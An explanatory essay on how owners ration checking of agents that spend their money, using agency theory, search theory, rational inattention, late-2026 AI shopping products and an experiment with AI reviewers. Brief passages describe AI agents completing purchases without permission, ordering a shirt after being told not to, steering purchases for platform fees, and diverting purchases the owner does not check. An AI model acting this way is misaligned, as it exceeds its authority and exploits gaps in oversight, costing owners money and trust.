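# How Much Owners Watch an Agent That Spends Their Money: Costly Attention, Monitoring and Undetected Losses

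## Delegated spending and the cost of watching it

In delegated spending, a person or firm that owns money lets an agent choose and pay for things with it. Companies give employees purchasing cards, shareholders leave budgets to managers, and households can now have an AI system order the groceries. This saves the owner time, but the owner has to check each purchase to know whether it was the one wanted, and checking uses up some of the time saved.

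In this example, an owner delegates 100 purchases a month. A purchase that matches what the owner wanted is worth $50. One that doesn't match is called a divergence, and it loses $200 if nobody catches it, for instance because the wrong part goes into the machine or the nonrefundable ticket is for the wrong weekend. A full check compares one order with what the owner wanted and takes $4 worth of the owner's time. It always catches a divergence, and the owner then cancels the purchase and neither gains nor loses from it.

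Checking every purchase costs this owner $400 a month. If five of the 100 purchases diverge, checking is worth the cost because it prevents a $1,000 loss. If only one diverges, checking prevents a loss of only $200, so a sensible owner stops. The checking threshold is the divergence rate above which checking is worth its cost. When the agent improves from five divergences a month to one, undetected divergences therefore rise from none to one.

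That small calculation contains the whole claim at issue, which has three steps:

1. The agent improves. Delegation gets cheaper, and a smaller share of the agent's purchases diverge.
2. The owner checks less, and is right to, because each check now finds less.
3. More divergence goes unseen than before, even though the agent produces less of it.

Any of these steps can occur without the next. An owner may keep checking a good agent out of habit. Or the owner may check less, but the agent may have improved so much that unseen divergence falls anyway.

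This argument draws on several fields and has no single founding paper. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act for others, explains why divergence happens and what it costs. Later work on rational inattention adds the idea that attention is scarce and that people ration it sensibly. Psychologists who study how people supervise machines have evidence on whether real supervisors behave that way. The evidence on AI agents that spend money is only a few years old.

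### The costs of an agent

Agency theory usually starts from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which is about the managers and shareholders of corporations. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party (the "principal", here the owner) engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. The problems come from this authority. The concern is older than the paper, which opens with Adam Smith's remark of 1776 that company directors are "managers rather of other people's money than of their own" and watch over it less anxiously.

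Economists call this problem hidden action. The agent does something that affects the owner, who can see it only in part or only by spending time or money to check. A card statement shows a $38 charge at a supermarket, but not the cheaper brand on the next shelf or the instruction that the agent misread.

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of such a relationship into monitoring, bonding and residual loss.

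Monitoring costs are what the owner spends to limit divergence. In the example, the owner checks everything with the agent that diverges five times in 100, and monitoring costs $400 a month.

Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the owner, or that it will make good any harm it does. Jensen and Meckling mention audited accounts, bonds against malfeasance and contractual limits on a manager's powers. Suppose the improved agent binds itself to a list of approved sellers, which costs 50 cents in extra searching per purchase, or $50 a month. If the list reduces divergences from 1.5 to 1 per 100 purchases, it prevents an expected loss of $100 a month and is worth having.

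Jensen and Meckling define residual loss as the harm that remains after both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding worth doing. The owner does not check the improved agent, so its residual loss is one uncaught divergence a month, or $200. If a careless owner ignored the agent that diverges five times in 100, the $1,000 lost would not be residual loss in this sense, because $400 of checking would have prevented it.

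Agency costs are therefore $400 with the older agent, all of it monitoring, and $250 with the improved one, made up of $50 of bonding and $200 of residual loss. The total has fallen, but the residual loss, which nobody sees, has risen from zero.

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. A limit of $60 per purchase is monitoring in this sense, and it takes almost none of the owner's attention after the first day. But it would not block the purchase of a wrong part that costs $45 and stops a machine.

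They also warn against treating every agency cost as waste. A firm whose managers always did what shareholders wanted, at no cost to anyone, would be worth more than any real firm, but no such firm is possible. They argue that calling a real firm inefficient by comparison is like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce. Likewise, a rise in undetected divergence does not by itself show that the owner has made a mistake. Showing that requires identifying a feasible arrangement that would have left the owner better off.

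Their answer to who bears the loss is harder to apply to shopping agents. In their model, a founder owns a whole firm, sells some of the shares and stays on as manager. If he keeps 95 percent, a dollar of the firm's money spent on his own comforts costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more of it. The buyers of the shares foresee this and pay less for them, so the founder, who is the agent, bears the whole fall in the firm's value. This result depends on the buyers forecasting his behavior correctly on average. A household that turns on a shopping agent sets no such price, so if it underestimates the divergence rate, it gets no discount to make up for the purchases it fails to catch.

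### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The phrases "makes fewer mistakes", "fewer mistakes get through" and "mistakes cost less" can refer to different things, so we need separate names for four quantities.

The *divergence rate*, *q*, is the share of the agent's purchases that diverge before any check. A more reliable agent has a lower *q*.

The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of divergent purchases that checking finds. If the owner picks purchases at random and checks them fully, the catch rate equals the share checked. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, an owner who fully checks the 20 riskiest of 100 purchases may catch most of the divergent ones, while an owner who glances at all 100 may catch few.

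*Undetected divergence* is divergence that no check catches. It is *q*(1 − *c*) per purchase and *Nq*(1 − *c*) over *N* purchases. A divergent purchase that no check stopped counts as undetected even if the owner finds out later, for instance on arriving at the wrong hotel.

The *owner's total cost* is the cost of checking plus the loss from undetected divergence. In the example, if the owner checks *m* purchases, it is $4 × *m* + $200 × *N* × *q*(1 − *c*). This total excludes bonding, which the agent pays for, at least at first.

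| Agent and checking | Purchases | Divergence rate | Catch rate | Undetected, per purchase | Undetected, in total | Owner's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, all checked | 100 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 | $400 |
| Improved agent, none checked | 100 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1 | $200 |
| Improved agent, all checked | 100 | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0 | $400 |
| Better agent still, more delegated, none checked | 300 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5 | $300 |

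From the first row to the second, the divergence rate falls by four fifths and the owner's total cost halves, while undetected divergence rises from zero. The owner could keep undetected divergence at zero by checking everything the improved agent buys, but the checks would cost $400 and avoid a loss of $200.

In the bottom row, undetected divergence per purchase is half what it is with the improved agent that nobody checks, but the total is 50% higher. The owner's total cost also rises, from $200 to $300, yet the owner is better off. With 300 purchases a month, most of them worth $50, the owner clears about $14,600 after costs, compared with $4,750 with 100 purchases. A larger total loss can mean that the owner has found more for the agent to do.

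The top two rows are also an extreme case, because the owner goes from checking everything to checking nothing. Most owners start somewhere in between, and for them checking less doesn't necessarily increase undetected divergences per purchase. An owner who catches 90 percent of divergences when the rate is 5 percent misses divergences in 0.5 percent of purchases. If the rate then drops to 1 percent, the owner would have to miss more than half of divergences to exceed that figure. Catching only 60 percent would leave divergences undetected in 0.4 percent of purchases. In general, undetected divergences per purchase rise only if the share the owner misses grows by a larger factor than the divergence rate shrinks. The claim is stronger for owners who used to check more thoroughly.

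### Where divergence comes from

All of this arithmetic assumes that the agent's divergence rate is fixed. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the agent diverges.

An agent may simply make a mistake while trying to buy what the owner wants. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page for the company's browsing agent, lists errors such as clicking the wrong button, adding the wrong quantity of an item and completing a purchase without permission. These errors are equally likely whether or not the owner is watching, so if the owner stops checking, more of them get through, but the agent makes no more of them than before.

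An agent with a biased objective consistently aims at something a little different from what the owner wants. An employee on commission, for example, favors the supplier who pays it. In the commentary *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who founded the company Integria AI, writes that an AI agent has a conflict of interest its user cannot see once its platform earns fees, paid placement or advertising money from merchants. Because the bias always pushes purchases in the same direction, a modest sample can in principle reveal it. In practice, each purchase may look acceptable by itself, and the owner has to know what else was on offer to notice a problem.

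The same difficulty arises with an agent who merely avoids effort. Jensen and Meckling thought that the manager's weaker incentive to search for profitable ventures was likely the most important conflict between managers and shareholders, more important than his perquisites. If a purchasing agent never looks for a better deal, anyone checking his orders will find mediocre ones but no bad ones.

In deliberate diversion, the agent knows that the owner would object and goes ahead for its own benefit, as when an employee pads an invoice or sends business to a friend at a bad price. Such an agent has a reason to notice which purchases the owner checks and to divert the others, so its divergence rate depends on the checking. In the table, the improved agent diverges in 1 percent of purchases whether the owner checks all of them or none. That is plausible for error and usually for bias, but doubtful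 for diversion, because the rate may rise when the owner stops checking.

A card statement will not show the owner why the agent bought from the more expensive shop. A $38 charge for coffee there could result from a misread instruction, a paid ranking or a kickback.

### What AI agents can buy in late 2026

As of December 2026, consumers can have an AI agent shop for and pay for ordinary goods online, but the main products still prompt the owner for approval during the process.

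OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents on November 13, 2026. The service requires a security check for every purchase and starts with Pro plan subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the card network issues a token that stands in for the real card number (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

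Google followed four days later by making the task mode of its Gemini assistant free in six countries. Gemini can compare products, apply a discount code and check out through Google Pay. Users can set a hard spending cap in advance, and the assistant should pause for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). In the same report, Google vice president Josh Woodward concedes that testing had not eliminated all mistakes. Some of the newer features start in the United States, but Google did not say where payments are available, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. A new page in Google Wallet lists what Gemini has bought. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*,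 found it on the web version but not yet in the Android app.

Google is more cautious in its help pages than in its announcements. It says the browsing agent may hand the final step of a financial transaction back to the user, but it does not promise that its safeguards cover every risk. For scheduled tasks, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

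Amazon's Auto Buy feature is narrower. It tracks an item's price and buys the item when it goes on sale (Godwin, 2026, *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature*). Amazon has also blocked Meta's assistant from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has announced limits of its own (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). So what an agent can buy depends on which sellers will deal with it as well as on what its owner permits.

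An approval screen differs from the $4 check in the example. It shows the items and the total, so an owner who reads it can catch a wrong quantity. A fingerprint proves who approved the order, but not how carefully they reviewed it. The screen also may not show the options the agent passed over. Wagman imagines a family vacation that goes wrong even though the owner authorized every payment and every merchant delivered. The agent stayed within the $5,000 budget but booked nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

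Records can also be accurate without connecting a charge to the task the agent was given. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. A bill before the US Senate, S. 5051, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do, but it would not expressly require those records to be linked across all the companies involved.

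Owners may not approve every purchase for long. Wagman argues that they should not, because an agent that needs permission each time is only "a faster checkout button". Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. The owner would then approve the limits once and decide separately whether to check any purchases made within them.

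## When a check pays for itself

The $4 check in the example never misses a divergence. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, built a theory of contracts on the same assumption, which gives the simplest rule for when to check. Many real checks miss some divergences, and this changes the rule in a way that matters for the claim that better agents lead to more unseen divergence.

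### A check that never misses

In Townsend's model, one person has an income that nobody else can see. He wants to share the risk with a second person, who can learn the true figure only if the first pays for a verification. The verification, which Townsend compares to an audit, is always accurate. The best contract leaves a range of outcomes unverified. A firm that does well pays its bondholders the fixed sum it promised and nobody audits it, while a firm that does badly defaults and is audited. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because the insured person files no claim for a small loss and the insurer has nothing to investigate.

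The best arrangement can leave some things unverified even when verification is perfect. But Townsend's audits are meant to stop an informed person from misreporting his income, while the owner's check is meant to find a wrong order in time to cancel it.

A check pays for itself when *q* × $200 is more than $4, so the owner's threshold for checking is a divergence rate of 2%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents. Factories use the same ratio to decide whether to inspect incoming parts. If an uncaught divergence cost the owner $2,000, the threshold would be 0.2%. If a check cost $1 and the loss stayed at $200, it would be 0.5%.

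If the agent diverges in 3% of purchases, a check saves the owner $6 on average and costs $4, so the owner checks every purchase and misses nothing. If the agent improves to 1.5%, a check saves only $3 on average, so the owner stops checking. The owner then loses an average of $3 per purchase without seeing it, but the total cost per purchase falls from $4 to $3.

Undetected divergence jumps from zero to its highest level when the agent improves to just below 2%, because the owner then stops checking. If the agent improves from 5% to 3%, undetected divergence stays at zero because the owner still checks everything. If it improves from 1.5% to 0.5%, undetected divergence falls because the owner was already checking nothing. Even at its highest, the unseen loss is less than $4 per purchase, because the owner would keep checking if more were at stake.

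If the purchases are all alike, each check is worth the same, so the owner does best by checking either all of them or none, rather than a random share. At 3%, an owner who checks a random half spends $2 per purchase and loses $3, which is worse than spending $4 to check them all. At 1.5%, the same owner spends $2 and loses $1.50, which is worse than checking none and losing $3.

The all-or-nothing rule fails when purchases differ in how often they diverge. Suppose 90 of the 100 purchases are routine reorders that diverge 0.5% of the time, and the other ten are unusual orders that diverge 12% of the time. The average rate is 1.65%, which is below the threshold, so an owner following the rule would check nothing and lose $330 a month. Checking only the ten unusual orders would cost $40 and leave $90 of unseen loss, for a total of $130.

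The rule can also fail when the agent responds to being watched. Townsend shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about when to audit, because the threat of an audit can keep people honest even if the auditor does not always come. This advantage matters mainly when the agent diverts money deliberately.

### A check that may miss

An owner who glances at an order for ten seconds will miss things that a ten-minute reading would catch, so the owner has to decide how long to look. The mathematics for this decision comes from the hunt for submarines. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group during the Second World War. Searchers later used the same mathematics to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off the coast of Spain in 1966.

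Koopman assumed that the chance of missing a target shrinks exponentially with the effort spent looking. If the target is there and takes κ (kappa) minutes to find on average, the chance of missing it after *v* minutes is e^(−*v*/κ). With κ = 5, the searcher misses it 37% of the time after five minutes, 14% after ten and 5% after fifteen. A searcher who has not yet found the target is as likely to find it in the next minute as in the first. The formula suits someone who looks steadily with no idea where the target is.

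*The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957), the third in a series of papers, shows how to divide a limited amount of effort among many places. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) describes the best plan, which gives no effort to places where the target is unlikely to be. Every other place gets an amount that grows with the logarithm of the target's probability of being there. If the search fails, the target is equally likely to be in any of the places searched.

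*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this theory to a person who checks drafts written by an AI. Each draft has at most one defect that matters, and has one with probability *q*. The checker knows *q*, decides in advance how long to look, and uses all of that time. A defect that the checker finds takes *r* minutes to repair, and one that the checker misses takes up *L* minutes later.

To find the best time, let *u* be the chance that the draft has a defect that the checker has not yet found. It starts at *q* and shrinks as the search goes on:

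*u* = *q* × e^(−*v*/κ)

In the next minute, the checker finds the defect with a probability of about *u*/κ, which saves *L* − *r* minutes. Another minute of looking is therefore worth its cost as long as *u*(*L* − *r*)/κ is more than 1. The checker should stop when *u* has fallen to

*q*₀ = κ / (*L* − *r*)

If *q* starts below *q*₀, even the first minute of checking is not worthwhile, and the checker should not look at all. The value of *u* at the end of the search is also the share of drafts that go out with a defect, so undetected divergence per draft is the smaller of *q* and *q*₀. While *q* is above *q*₀, a better AI reduces the checking time, κ × ln(*q*/*q*₀), but does not change the share of drafts that go out with a defect.

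In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect loses 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. With an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, the checker spends 12.3 minutes on each draft and finds about 92% of the defects. With an AI that errs in 1%, the checker spends less than a minute and finds 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes per draft, as long as the rate stays above the threshold.

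The same approach applies to the purchasing owner. Suppose the owner can search an order little by little, and the search needed to find a divergence costs $1 of time on average. Four dollars' worth of searching then finds 98% of divergences, which is almost as good as the full $4 check, and the owner can stop early. Canceling an order costs nothing, so the threshold is $1/$200, or 0.5%.

| Divergence rate | Full check: undetected, per purchase | Full check: owner's total cost, per purchase | Search: spent, per purchase | Search: catch rate | Search: undetected, per purchase | Search: owner's total cost, per purchase |
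|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $4.00 | $2.30 | 90% | 0.5% | $3.30 |
| 3% | 0% | $4.00 | $1.79 | 83% | 0.5% | $2.79 |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | $3.00 | $1.10 | 67% | 0.5% | $2.10 |
| 1% | 1% | $2.00 | $0.69 | 50% | 0.5% | $1.69 |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | $0.50 | $0 | 0% | 0.25% | $0.50 |

When the agent's divergence rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, the owner with the full check goes from catching every divergence to catching none. The owner who searches now misses 33% of divergences instead of 17%, but divergences are half as common, so undetected ones stay at 0.5% of purchases. This owner has sensibly checked less without letting more through, so the last step of the claim fails.

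While this owner is still checking, reducing the effort of searching lowers undetected divergence, but improving the agent does not. If an order page showed the original instruction next to the item and halved the effort of searching, the threshold would fall to 0.25%, and so would undetected divergence per purchase for any agent whose divergence rate is above that.

### When a quick look finds little

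This result depends on how the search works. An owner who finds a wrong item will probably cancel the order and stop reading, rather than use all the time set aside for it. Lijo also works out this case. With the same costs as before, slightly more drafts go out with defects when the AI errs less often. The share is 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

This happens because the checker now keeps looking until a draft that still seems fine has only a 0.85% chance of being defective, whichever AI wrote it. With a worse AI, the checker catches more defects, so fewer drafts pass with that remaining risk. The effect is tiny at the divergence rates in the purchasing example. With the $1 search, cutting the divergence rate from 3% to 1.5% raises undetected divergence from 0.487 to 0.495 per 100 purchases.

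The exponential detection law matters more. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. With two other detection curves, Lijo finds that the rate of undetected defects drifts as the AI improves.

The stopping rule determines the direction of the drift. Let *h* be the chance per minute of finding a divergence that exists but has not yet been found. If the owner checks at all and stops at the best point, undetected divergence per purchase equals 1/(*h*(*L* − *r*)). Under Koopman's law *h* never changes, so neither does undetected divergence.

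Suppose instead that the obvious errors turn up first and the rest are hard to find, so *h* falls during the search. The owner spends less time checking a better agent's work and stops while *h* is still high, so fewer defects go undetected. With Lijo's costs and such a curve (a Weibull curve with shape 0.5), 2.4% of drafts have undetected defects when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 1.1% do when it errs 2% of the time.

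The opposite happens when a search starts slowly, for instance because the owner first has to recall the instruction. Then *h* rises during the search, and because the owner spends less time searching a better agent's work, the search ends while *h* is still low. With a Weibull shape of 2, undetected defects rise from about 0.2% of drafts to 0.3% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. At an error rate of about 1.3%, the checker stops checking altogether, and undetected defects jump from about 0.4% of drafts to 1.3%.

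The full $4 check is the extreme case of a slow start, because the owner learns nothing until the whole $4 is spent and then learns everything. So a better agent leads to more unseen divergence per purchase when a partial check reveals little. An owner can spot a wrong quantity at a glance, but has to search for flights to learn that the agent passed over a cheaper one, and half a search may reveal nothing. The claim is much more likely to be true for divergences like the missed flight.

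### AI reviewers who know the error rate

Lijo also tested whether reviewers check more when they know errors are more common. The reviewers were AI models, so Lijo could set the true error rate and tell them what it was. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the drafts, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also from Anthropic, then reviewed the drafts. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer could not rely on memory.

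The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours of lost time. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run.

In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always did. So it went from usually checking nothing to usually checking every line somewhere between 2% and 5%, close to the break-even point for the costs in its instructions.

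In 96% of reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. The average number of lookups still rose smoothly, by about 2.2 for each unit of ln *q*, because the share of reviews with all nine lookups grew with *q*. A researcher who measured only average effort would have wrongly concluded that the reviewer adjusted gradually, as in Lijo's model.

Partial checks could do slightly better than all-or-nothing checking in this task, because they still caught some errors. In a separate part of the experiment, Lijo limited the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 defective drafts at each limit. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves an expected loss of about 20 minutes, for a total of 23, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none. At 2%, one lookup saves less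 than a minute. The reviewer gave up these small savings.

These results are closer to the threshold rule for a perfect check than to Koopman's search, partly because of the task. Nine lookups found every planted error, whereas under Koopman's law some chance of a miss always remains. At error rates of 10% or more, the reviewer checked everything and no errors got through, so there was no steady rate of undetected errors to observe.

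The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens below the threshold, where unseen errors should rise if the claim is right. None of the drafts at the 2% rate contained an error, and only one at the 5% rate did. The experiment therefore shows that the reviewer checked less when errors were rarer, but it does not measure the losses that followed.

Lijo tested only one reviewer model, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The model's instructions stated the costs, and at 2%, every review with no more than one lookup spelled out the cost comparison, so the model was largely doing the arithmetic it had been given. An owner at home has no such figures. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, but Lijo could not compare the two because the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

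### Why the owner still gains

A more reliable agent can raise, lower or leave unchanged the amount of undetected divergence, depending on the check. But it never raises the owner's total cost, provided that the owner knows the divergence rate, bears the whole loss, and pays the same for a given amount of checking whatever the rate is.

The proof compares checking plans. A plan is any rule about what to check and for how long, such as "check nothing" or "spend two minutes on each order". Suppose a plan costs *K* per purchase and has a catch rate of *c*. The owner's total cost per purchase under that plan is then

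*K* + $200 × *q*(1 − *c*)

1. If the owner keeps the same plan, the total cost cannot fall when *q* rises, because 1 − *c* is never negative.
2. Take an agent that diverges in 3% of purchases and find the cheapest plan for it.
3. Using that same plan with an agent that diverges in 1.5% costs no more, by step 1.
4. The cheapest plan for the 1.5% agent costs no more than the plan in step 3, so the owner's total cost is no higher with the better agent.

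The same argument works for any two divergence rates and any kind of search. An owner with a better agent can always keep checking as before, so the owner will check less only if that costs less overall, even after counting the losses that nobody sees.

Total cost leaves out the value of the purchases, which adds to the gain. With the full check, an improvement from 3% to 1.5% saves the owner $100 a month and yields another 1.5 purchases that match what the owner wanted, worth $75. With a perfect check, the owner saves on supervision only after stopping it. An improvement from 5% to 3% therefore does not reduce the total cost, because the owner pays $400 for checking either way. The only gain is $100 from two more good purchases.

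Each of the three conditions matters. Lijo shows that an owner who overestimates the agent's reliability may check too little and lose as a result.

The condition that checking takes the same time at every divergence rate can fail if the checker stops at the first error, because a search with a given time limit then ends sooner when errors are common. With Lijo's figures, the expected loss per draft, including repairs and missed defects, peaks at 22 minutes when the error rate is about 41%, then falls to 15 minutes when every draft is defective. It falls because the checker spends less time searching clean drafts. This exception matters little in practice, since few owners would keep an agent that is wrong so often, but it shows that the proof needs the condition.

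The condition that the owner bears the whole loss is more likely to fail in practice, because the person who checks is often an employee. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI and choose how carefully to verify its work. If the worker's interests match the institution's, access to the AI never makes the institution worse off, because it only adds to the worker's options. But a better AI can make the institution worse off if the worker bears only part of the loss from a failure.

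In the paper's main illustration, an improvement in the AI can leave the institution worse off. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the institution, while a failure loses them 6 and 12. For a quick worker, the effort of doing the task by hand subtracts 1 unit from the worker's value and 0.3 from the institution's. If this worker can't spot the AI's mistakes and the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker expects 3.5 units from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating, and so does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating is worth 3.8 units, so the worker hands the task over without checking. The worker gains 0.3 units, but the institution's expected value falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the improved AI still fails more often than the worker did.

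## How an owner with costly attention decides what to notice

With the $4 check and the minute-by-minute search, the owner decides only how much of a given check to do. An owner going through a month of orders can also choose what to look at, such as only large sums or unfamiliar sellers, or the dates on a plane ticket but not the fare. Rational inattention is the theory of how people make this choice when attention is costly.

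The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory of rational inattention in papers from 1998 and 2003. Its premise is that absorbing information takes effort, even when the information is freely available. An owner who overlooks a wrong date on an order page may therefore have judged correctly that dates are usually not worth the effort of reading.

The theory assigns a cost to how much the owner ends up knowing, then works out what is best to know given that cost, without describing how the owner gathers information. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider this its main attraction, because the modeler does not have to assume what people learn or how they learn it. They also derived a simple rule for choices among a few options, such as approving or blocking a purchase.

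### The price of attention

Sims took his measure of information from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is. For a purchase that diverges with probability *q*, it is

*H*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

Entropy is zero when the owner is sure either way and peaks at 0.693 when the odds are even. It falls to 0.325 at a divergence rate of 10% and 0.056 at 1%, because an owner who expects a purchase to be fine has little to learn about it.

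Matějka and McKay explain the measure through yes-or-no questions. The owner can ask any yes-or-no question about a large batch of purchases, for instance whether the first 50 contain a divergence. If the owner chooses the questions well, finding every divergence takes about 100 questions per 100 purchases when half of them diverge, 47 when 10% diverge and 8 when 1% do.

Most looks leave some doubt, so in the theory the cost of a look depends on its mutual information, the average amount by which it lowers entropy. The price of attention, λ (lambda), is what the owner pays per unit of mutual information. At λ = $100, a look that lowers entropy from 0.325 to an average of 0.274 costs about $5.

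At that price, complete certainty about a purchase costs $32.50 if the agent diverges 10% of the time, so the numbers below suit purchases that are hard to judge and for which no $4 check exists. If the agent diverges 1% of the time, certainty costs only $5.60. This is a peculiarity of the entropy cost, since a real check usually costs the same however reliable the agent is. Under the theory, an owner can also learn whether the first 50 orders contain a divergence by paying for one question, when in practice someone would have to look at all 50.

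### Two impressions, two actions

As before, the owner gains *g* = $50 by approving a good purchase, loses *L* = $200 by approving a divergent one, and neither gains nor loses by blocking a purchase. The earlier checks never led the owner to block a good purchase, but a hurried look can, for example when the seller is unfamiliar.

Matějka and McKay prove that under the best strategy, each action follows from only one state of belief. If two impressions both led the owner to approve, the owner would have spent attention telling them apart and then ignored the difference. So after every look, the owner either thinks the purchase looks fine and approves it, or thinks it looks suspicious and blocks it.

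Their choice rule gives the chance that the owner approves a purchase whose true value is *v*:

*p*e^(*v*/λ) / (*p*e^(*v*/λ) + 1 − *p*)

*p* is the share of purchases that the owner approves. Written as odds, the rule starts from the average odds of approval, *p* to 1 − *p*, and multiplies them by e^(*g*/λ) for a good purchase or e^(−*L*/λ) for a divergent one. At λ = $100, these factors are 1.65 and 0.135. If attention cost less, both factors would be further from 1 and the owner would make fewer mistakes. If it were very expensive, both would be close to 1 and the owner would decide almost entirely on the agent's reputation.

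The rule also shows how risky the approved purchases are:

1. Let *a* be the share of approved purchases that diverge, and *b* the share of blocked purchases that do. Combining the choice rule with Bayes' rule gives *a*/*b* = e^(−*L*/λ), or 0.135 in the example.
2. The same calculation for good purchases gives (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) = e^(*g*/λ), or 1.65.
3. These are two equations in two unknowns. Solving them gives *a* = *q*_low and *b* = *q*_high, where

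*q*_low = (1 − e^(−*g*/λ)) / (e^(*L*/λ) − e^(−*g*/λ))

*q*_high = (e^(*g*/λ) − 1) / (e^(*g*/λ) − e^(−*L*/λ))

In the example, *q*_low is 5.8% and *q*_high is 42.9%. Neither formula includes the agent's divergence rate, so the purchases that the owner approves after looking carry a 5.8% risk whether the agent diverges in 10% of purchases or 30%.

Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, call this property "locally invariant posteriors". A posterior is what someone believes after looking. It is invariant only locally because the divergence rate has to lie between the two bounds. The approved and blocked purchases together must contain all the divergences, so the owner approves a share

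*p* = (*q*_high − *q*) / (*q*_high − *q*_low)

When *q* is below *q*_low, this share would have to exceed 100%, so the owner's best option is to approve everything without looking. When *q* is above *q*_high, the owner blocks everything without looking.

### Why unseen divergence rises and then falls

Between the bounds, undetected divergence per purchase is the share approved times the risk in each approved purchase:

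*q*_low × (*q*_high − *q*) / (*q*_high − *q*_low)

Undetected divergence rises as the divergence rate *q* falls towards *q*_low, because the owner approves more purchases from a better agent and each approved purchase is as risky as before. Once *q* reaches *q*_low, the owner approves everything, so undetected divergence equals *q* and falls with it.

| Divergence rate | Approved | Catch rate | Undetected, per purchase | Good purchases blocked, per 100 purchases | Attention cost, per purchase | Net value, per purchase |
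|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 93% | 2.0% | 37 | $8.81 | $3.51 |
| 20% | 62% | 82% | 3.6% | 22 | $10.22 | $11.68 |
| 10% | 89% | 49% | 5.1% | 6 | $5.13 | $26.34 |
| 5.8% | 100% | 0% | 5.8% | 0 | $0 | $35.50 |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 0 | $0 | $45.00 |

When an agent's divergence rate falls from 30% to 5.8%, undetected divergence nearly triples. Over 100 purchases a month, the unseen loss rises from about $400 to $1,160. If the rate falls further, to 2%, the loss returns to $400. An unreliable agent and a reliable one can therefore leave the same unseen loss, because the owner distrusts the first and blocks most of its purchases, while the second seldom diverges.

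The table also shows that undetected divergence can rise without a fall in attention spending, though the two usually go together. When the agent's divergence rate falls from 30% to 20%, the owner spends more on attention, but undetected divergence still rises because the owner starts letting purchases through. Attention spending peaks at about $10.40 per purchase, when the divergence rate is 22%. Above that rate, an improvement makes an agent that was too unreliable to bother with worth checking.

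Dean's *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (2022) presents a model by Bartoš and colleagues in which an employer or landlord decides how closely to read applications from different groups. Close reading is most valuable when the average applicant is near the borderline. An employer who would reject the average applicant therefore reads applications from the group with the worse reputation less closely, while a landlord who would accept the average applicant reads that group's applications more closely. Owners who delegate are usually in the landlord's position, since few people keep an agent whose average purchase they would refuse. These owners therefore give a better agent less attention.

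### How this compares with simpler checks

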